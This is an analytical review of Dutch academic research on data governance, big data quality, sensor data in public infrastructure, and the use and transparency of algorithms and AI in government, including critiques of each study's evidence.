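Wahyudi and colleagues define a pattern as a "proven" series of activities, which is too strong. They show how one company dealt with its data, but do not measure whether the patterns led to better data or more successful campaigns. They acknowledge that the patterns need testing in other fields. The first pattern also solves only half of the problem in its own example, because removing fake accounts makes social media data more accurate but does not add the older customers who rarely post there.

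Wahyudi also studied financial companies. In a survey cited in *Antecedents of big data quality*, more than half of financial service organisations said that big data had not delivered the value they expected, and data quality was one of the main reasons. Another of Wahyudi's papers investigates how the usual characteristics of big data, such as volume and speed, relate to the traditional dimensions of data quality. The same characteristic can improve quality in one way and reduce it in another. For example, a fast stream of payment records may arrive in time to stop fraud but leave little time to check them for errors.

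These studies and the telecom case are about companies, so they are weaker evidence about government. A ministry can have the same problem with definitions, for instance when municipalities count homeless people differently. But it may have less freedom to choose its data suppliers, and it can't exclude citizens whose records are messy.

Good data also do not guarantee a good decision. In the second round of Bharosa's game, the mayor had more up-to-date information but found it harder to concentrate on deciding. *Factors influencing big data decision-making quality* (2017), by Janssen, van der Voort and Wahyudi, examines what affects decisions that organisations base on big data. According to the summary on TU Delft's list, the literature had paid little attention to this.

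### Brous on sensors and public infrastructure

Most of Brous's evidence comes from government. Agencies that look after roads, dykes and pipes increasingly get data from sensors, which could show them when something needs repair. In *Factors Influencing Adoption of IoT for Data-driven Decision Making in Asset Management*, Brous, Janssen and colleagues (2017) concluded that few of these organisations had moved to data-driven decision-making, and argued that doing so requires a data governance strategy to ensure data quality, manage expectations and build trust.

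Brous approached the subject through the "duality of technology", the organisation scholar Wanda Orlikowski's theory that people shape a technology and the technology then shapes how they work. For example, engineers decide where to put sensors in a road and what they should measure. Once readings come in, planners may start to schedule repairs around them and pay less attention to roads without sensors. *Internet of Things adoption for reconfiguring decision-making processes in asset management* describes a similar effect in two water management cases, where real-time data changed how organisations made decisions and they had to adapt their structure and processes.

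The thesis starts with three public cases: a measurement system at the roads agency Rijkswaterstaat, another system at the Delfland water authority, and groundwater measurement in Rotterdam. From these and the literature Brous built a model with three main parts:

1. The components are the data, the technology and the "agents" who work with them.
2. Data governance covers the organisation's capability to manage its data, their alignment with its aims, compliance with rules, and clarity about what the data mean.
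3. The environments are the surroundings that affect the rest.

Brous treats the data infrastructure as a complex adaptive system, whose parts keep adjusting to each other and to their surroundings. Existing models tended to describe a fixed system, which made it difficult to add a new source of data. *Next Generation Data Infrastructures* (Brous, Janssen and Herder, 2019) also presents the model this way. In the thesis, the model is an ontology, a formal description of things and their relations that software can check for contradictions.

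Brous tested the model on three further cases: Rijkswaterstaat's system for weighing vehicles while they drive, and smart meters and a local smart energy grid at the grid operator Stedin. The tests indicated that the model could improve people's understanding and give them practical advice on the benefits and risks of sensors. This is evidence that the model is usable, but showing that it improves agencies' decisions would require comparing decisions made with and without it.

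### When managers trust the results

Brous and Janssen (2020) argue in *Trusted decision-making* that an organisation needs mature data governance before its decision-makers can sufficiently trust the results of data science. They base this claim on two projects, one that managers accepted and one that managers rejected.

The first was at a large European public organisation that spends about €200 million a year on asphalt maintenance. Its traditional predictions of how long a road would last were right about a third of the time. Data scientists combined more than 40 datasets, including weather, traffic and inspections, and doubled the consistency of the predictions. The organisation had a framework for checking data quality, and every dataset had an owner responsible for improving it. The owners took part from the start and accepted the results.

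The second was at a European electricity grid operator that wanted to detect fraud without violating customers' privacy. The data came without descriptions, some columns had the wrong labels, and the subsidiary that supplied the data was sold during the project. After that, nobody could say exactly how the subsidiary had collected the data. After 18 months the team presented a model that, by its own account, greatly outperformed the existing methods. The managers called the data unreliable and did not adopt the model.

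This contrast fits the argument but also has another explanation. The grid operator had already spent millions on a commercial detection system, and the data scientists thought managers did not want to admit a mistake. They pointed out that the commercial system used the same data. If they were right, better governance might not have saved the model. But a data owner involved from the beginning might have dealt with the managers' doubts before they became firm.

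Two cases cannot show that mature governance is always necessary, and these two also differed in subject, organisation and the difficulty of their data. Brous and Janssen interviewed data scientists, data architects and governance officers, but not the managers who accepted or rejected the models, so they had only second-hand evidence about why those managers did or didn't trust the results.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that a model is right. The fraud team had a model that seemed to work but that nobody used, and a well-governed organisation could just as easily accept a poor model because the paperwork was in order.

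## How did these researchers move into AI in government?

Most of them came to AI through their work on data. Brous and Janssen (2020) argued in *Trusted decision-making* that managers need mature data governance before they can trust the results of data science. Janssen, Brous and colleagues extended the argument the same year, in *Data governance*, to AI systems that apply machine learning to data from many sources and help decide, for example, who gets a loan or a school place.

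### Why the 2020 framework starts with data

Organisations tend to concentrate on experimenting with algorithms, although acquiring and preparing the data often takes most of the time. Machine learning finds patterns in past records, so it can repeat the mistakes and bias in them. Agencies also exchange data more easily than they used to, including any errors in it. If a register still has a person's old address after a move, every system that draws on it will have the old address too.

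It is then hard to say who is at fault. The supplier of the data can argue that no dataset is perfect, while the agency that runs the system can blame the data. Janssen and colleagues therefore want organisations to agree in advance who has authority over data and algorithms, and who answers for them, from collection to destruction. They propose 13 principles:

| Principle | What it asks organisations to do |
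|---|---|
| Evaluate data quality and bias | Check the data that a system uses |
| Detect changing patterns | Find out why outcomes have changed, and check that they are still valid |
| Need to know | Share only what is necessary, such as an answer instead of a dataset |
| Bug bounty | Reward people who report errors |
| Inform when sharing | Tell people when government shares data about them |
| Data separation | Keep personal and sensitive data apart from the rest |
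| Citizens' control of data | Let people check their own data |
| Collecting data at the source | Get data where they arise, and know how |
| Minimise authorisation | Refuse access to anyone who does not need it |
| Distributed storage | Make it hard to combine data without permission |
| Data stewards | Make particular people accountable for data |
| Separation of concerns | Divide responsibilities so that nobody can misuse data alone |
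| Usefulness | Treat data as a valuable asset |

The 2020 framework takes data separation from the 2017 editorial on transparency-by-design, which was about publishing data. The framework is as much about withholding data as publishing it. Under the framework, even algorithms should be open only to controlled groups, such as auditors and scientists, because full publication might reveal bugs to hackers.

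### "Need to know" in a benefits decision

The article illustrates "need to know" with voting. A service that checks whether someone may vote should receive only confirmation that the person is at least 18, not their exact age.

The same principle could apply to a benefit for households that earn less than €40,000 a year (an invented limit). Under "need to know", the benefits agency asks the tax authority only whether a family's income is below the limit and gets a yes or a no, rather than the family's whole file, including debts and employers. The agency's algorithm can't use debts as a sign of fraud, because the agency never receives them.

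But if the tax record is wrong, the agency sees only a "no" and has no way to notice the mistake. The family has to notice it, so the principle depends on two others: telling people about the exchange and letting them check their data. The data steward then has to correct the record. Janssen and colleagues want other organisations that spot an error to wait for the steward's response before they use the data. That is sensible for most purposes, but it could leave a family without money in the meantime.

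"Need to know" can also make it harder to check for bias. An auditor has to know applicants' nationality to find out whether a system treats some nationalities worse than others. An agency could store this data separately and give only auditors access, but it would still have to collect it.

### What good data cannot fix

Janssen and colleagues discuss faults in algorithms. They warn that a model may work poorly on cases unlike its training data, ask for checks on false positives and false negatives, and prefer models whose reasoning people can follow. They also want people to be able to appeal. But most of the 13 principles are about data, and a model can do harm even when every record is correct.

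In an invented example, 10,000 families receive a benefit and 100 of them commit fraud. A model flags 90 of those 100, but also 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 honest families, so about 85 per cent of the families it flags are honest. Cleaner data might improve the model somewhat, but the principles would still leave the agency to decide how many false accusations it can accept and what an official must check before stopping a payment.

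The framework is also untested. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that there were hardly any good examples of data governance for such systems and that the principles are harder to carry out than they look.

### Can people spot a wrong suggestion?

Governments often answer worries about faulty models by leaving the final decision to an official. This only helps if officials notice when the algorithm is wrong. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020), Janssen, Hartog, Matheus and colleagues used an experiment to test whether officials notice such errors.

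Participants had to make the correct decision in various scenarios, under three conditions:

1. They decided without an algorithm.
2. They had suggestions from business rules, which are explicit instructions such as "refuse the permit if the form is incomplete".
3. They had suggestions from machine learning, which is usually harder to explain.

The suggestions could be right or wrong. People made more correct decisions with an algorithm than without one. Explainable AI combined with experience seemed to help them detect wrong suggestions, but even experienced people missed some.

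These results are compatible. Someone who is right seven times in ten alone will make better decisions on average by accepting every suggestion from an algorithm that is right nine times in ten, but will also pass on all of the algorithm's mistakes. If those mistakes fall mainly on one group of citizens, that group will benefit little from the better average. Janssen and colleagues conclude that being able to understand and trace a decision is not enough to prevent errors, and that agencies should also train their staff and choose algorithms carefully.

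The experiment needed scenarios with a known correct answer. In real cases, officials may disagree about the answer or learn it only years later, and they may have less time to look for mistakes. Business rules and machine learning also differ in ways other than how easy they are to explain, so a difference in results between those two conditions may not come from explanations alone.

### How little research there was in 2021

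Experiments like this were rare. In *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*, Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem (2021) reviewed studies of what AI means for the way governments make policy, enforce rules and provide services. They found 85 studies and kept 26, all published in the previous three years. Sixteen used literature reviews. Twenty-one were purely qualitative, two were quantitative and three combined both approaches. Four mentioned a specific theory, but none was designed to test or extend one. The data were public for only one study. The three researchers published their own data, in keeping with Zuiderwijk's earlier work.

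They called for more empirical research that explains the effects of AI instead of exploring them, and for studies of particular kinds of AI rather than AI in general. A chatbot that answers parking questions raises quite different problems from a model that predicts fraud. They also wanted research on managing risks, on measuring whether AI improves government, and on what happens when an agency extends a small project to its whole operation.

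The small number of studies that Zuiderwijk and colleagues report as a finding is partly a result of how they searched. They left out computer science, looked for their search terms mainly in titles, and read only the 30 of 68 results that the database Scopus ranked as most relevant. Studies were probably scarce, though less so than the total of 26 suggests. The review and the experiment also predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of where the field started than of where it is now.

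### From fixing the algorithm to changing the organisation

By 2025 Janssen was putting more emphasis on the organisation using the algorithm. In *AI-augmented government transformation* (2025), Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen argue that an agency has to change its tasks, roles and culture to use AI well. Their example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities falsely accused many people of fraud. They say reviews of such cases often concentrate on improving the algorithm, when the agency's practices also need to change.

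They interviewed 14 people who had worked on AI projects for public administrations in ten EU countries. Much of what they heard was about routine work. One manager's team had to train a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it was good enough. The same manager had 30 people looking after 14 AI applications, and they spent 65 per cent of their time on maintenance and improvement. Another organisation got staff from several departments to label data during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agency that budgets only for buying or building a system will therefore underestimate the cost.

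One interviewee pointed out that labelling data can also teach officials how an algorithm works. This might help with the problem in the 2020 experiment, since people who have seen how a model learns may be quicker to recognise a bad suggestion, but the interviews did not test this.

Twelve of the 14 interviewees were IT directors or managers, and the other two were professors. Tangi and colleagues chose projects that had at least reached the pilot stage, so they heard less about those that failed earlier. They also did not interview citizens or the officials who decide individual cases. The interviews are good evidence of what managers find difficult, but they can't show that a reorganised agency treats people more fairly.

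### Janssen on generative AI

The 2020 framework is harder to apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or software code. An agency can't collect data at the source if it buys a language model whose supplier doesn't disclose its training data. In January 2025, Janssen argued in *Responsible governance of generative AI* that governance should start from public values and not centre on data or technology.

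Janssen also gives more attention to faults in the model. A language model can mix invented names or references into an otherwise correct answer, and its developers may not understand why. Its answers can also get worse over time. If civil servants use it to write policy documents, its errors can enter the government's records and be passed on to later models trained on those documents. He therefore still wants agencies to know which data are original and to be able to trace them.

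Like Brous's thesis on infrastructure, the article describes a complex adaptive system, here one made up of people, rules, data and software. Janssen calls all of these "agents", a much broader meaning than the current one of AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Nobody controls the whole system, so he recommends a few simple principles, such as learning from mistakes and never relying on a single safeguard.

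"Joint accountability" is the most debatable of these. Janssen thinks it is unrealistic to divide responsibility precisely when the user, the developer and the supplier all affect the result. He wants them to share responsibility for the consequences and answer to each other. But a citizen who loses a benefit needs to know whom to complain to, and the three organisations can easily pass the complaint around. Suppliers may also have little reason to take part, and Janssen notes that big technology companies can put their own interests first.

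Janssen also warns of a related danger: partners who share responsibility may stop challenging each other. He proposes giving particular people in the organisation the job of defending particular public values, including by saying no to AI. Citizens' interests would then have an advocate, provided management listens. He also recommends testing the governance arrangements in a "sandbox", a protected trial environment, before using AI on real cases.

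### Does transparency about algorithms bring trust?

Janssen's list of possible safeguards includes algorithm registers, where agencies tell the public which algorithms they use. People often assume that this openness leads to trust. Outside the Delft group, Esther Nieuwenhuizen examined this assumption in a doctoral thesis defended at Utrecht University in September 2025.

According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, Nieuwenhuizen found that transparency can increase trust directly, by telling people why an algorithm produced a certain outcome, and indirectly, because agencies that have to show how they use algorithms often improve them. But citizens, journalists and regulators need different information, so no single form of transparency suits them all. This agrees with Matheus's Window Theory, in which different viewers see different things.

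Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments on recommendations that police algorithms give to citizens. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations of how people could get the outcome they wanted. The researchers concluded that any kind of explanation increased trust, perhaps because people saw that the government had made an effort. This direct effect is worrying. If people are responding to the effort, an agency could gain trust with an explanation that contains very little information, and a bad system might benefit as much as a good one. The Delft experiment was a more demanding test because it measured whether people could catch mistakes.

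The evidence on registers suggests the opposite. In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found that agencies disclose information selectively and that watchdogs and oversight authorities do not currently find the registers useful. However, having to fill one in may make an agency use its algorithms more responsibly, and Nieuwenhuizen calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

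The thesis recommends transparency-by-design, the term Janssen and Matheus had used for open data. Nieuwenhuizen applies it more strictly, arguing that an agency should ask whether to use an algorithm at all if it can't explain why the algorithm reaches a decision or how its staff use the result.

### Where the researchers went

Zuiderwijk stayed at Delft and is now associate professor of Data for Digital and Social Inclusion, according to edX. *Understanding Government's AI Readiness in Public Financial Management* (Sirait, Zuiderwijk and Janssen, 2025) examines what a government needs before it can adopt AI, using a case study of AI for financial advisors.

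Brous and Matheus each co-wrote one of the 2020 studies while in Janssen's research group. Klievink co-wrote a 2022 study with Giest, cited by Tangi and colleagues, on how AI changes the roles and duties of government. Wahyudi's work on big data deals with problems that also affect AI, such as biased records and conflicting definitions, but it is not about AI. The theses by Purwanto, Shaharudin and van Donge are not about AI either.

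Nouws, a newer doctoral researcher, made algorithms the main subject of *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (2026). Janssen was promotor, Roel Dobbe was copromotor, and Bharosa was on the committee. In earlier work with Janssen and Dobbe, Nouws described "digital cages", in which algorithms come to control civil servants and the systems around them. This does harm when the algorithm misrepresents a person's situation and nobody is free to depart from it.

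Bharosa took up a part-time chair in GovTech at Delft on 15 May 2021, for a five-year term. TU Delft's *Nitesh Bharosa appointed as GovTech professor at TPM* (2021) gives digital assistants that guide people through regulations as an example of GovTech. Bharosa planned a framework to help companies design GovTech products and policymakers judge them. He also expected friction where private products compete with the government's own, such as DigiD, the Dutch login for public services.

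Digicampus, a partnership of government, companies, researchers and civic groups, funded the chair and made Bharosa its scientific director. TU Delft describes itself and Digicampus as independent intermediaries between companies and government. Both may well be useful in that role, but Digicampus includes companies, so it is not fully independent of them. Bharosa seems aware of the risk, since he asks in the title of one publication whether GovTech is a "Trojan horse or blessing in disguise".

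AI is only one of Bharosa's subjects. His TU Delft page, *N. Bharosa*, lists work on the ethical risks of AI in public organisations and on human control over automated decisions, but also several papers on protecting government systems against quantum computers. According to his TU Delft biography, he has also been a crown member of the Social Economic Board since April 2024. Crown members serve the public interest and look for compromises between employers and employees.

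Van Veenstra moved from Delft into applied research and is now director of science at TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation TNO. TNO's page *Anne Fleur van Veenstra* describes experiments with municipalities on using data analysis and AI in social policy and the energy transition. She also holds a TNO-endowed chair at Leiden University in the governance of data and algorithms for urban policy.

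In her inaugural lecture there, on 20 March 2026, van Veenstra argued that regulation should begin with responsible experiments. Leiden University's *Unsafe and discriminatory algorithms* reports that she thinks even the best experts will be too late if they try to devise the rules first. She distinguishes three aims: trying out useful systems, protecting people from harms such as discrimination, and becoming less dependent on big technology companies. These aims often conflict. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives priority to protection, and companies complain that it is too complicated. Van Veenstra wants governments to find out which AI systems public services use and what effects those systems have, and to base the rules on that.

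This would supply some of the evidence that Zuiderwijk and colleagues found missing in 2021. But van Veenstra is too optimistic in saying that people will know the risks once they know how the experiments used AI. If a system wrongly stopped the benefits of one family in 5,000, a trial with 500 families would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a case, while a national scheme with a million families would have about 200. Small trials are good at finding common problems, but to find rare and serious ones, an agency has to keep checking after the trial ends. It also has to be able to put things right quickly for the families it has harmed.
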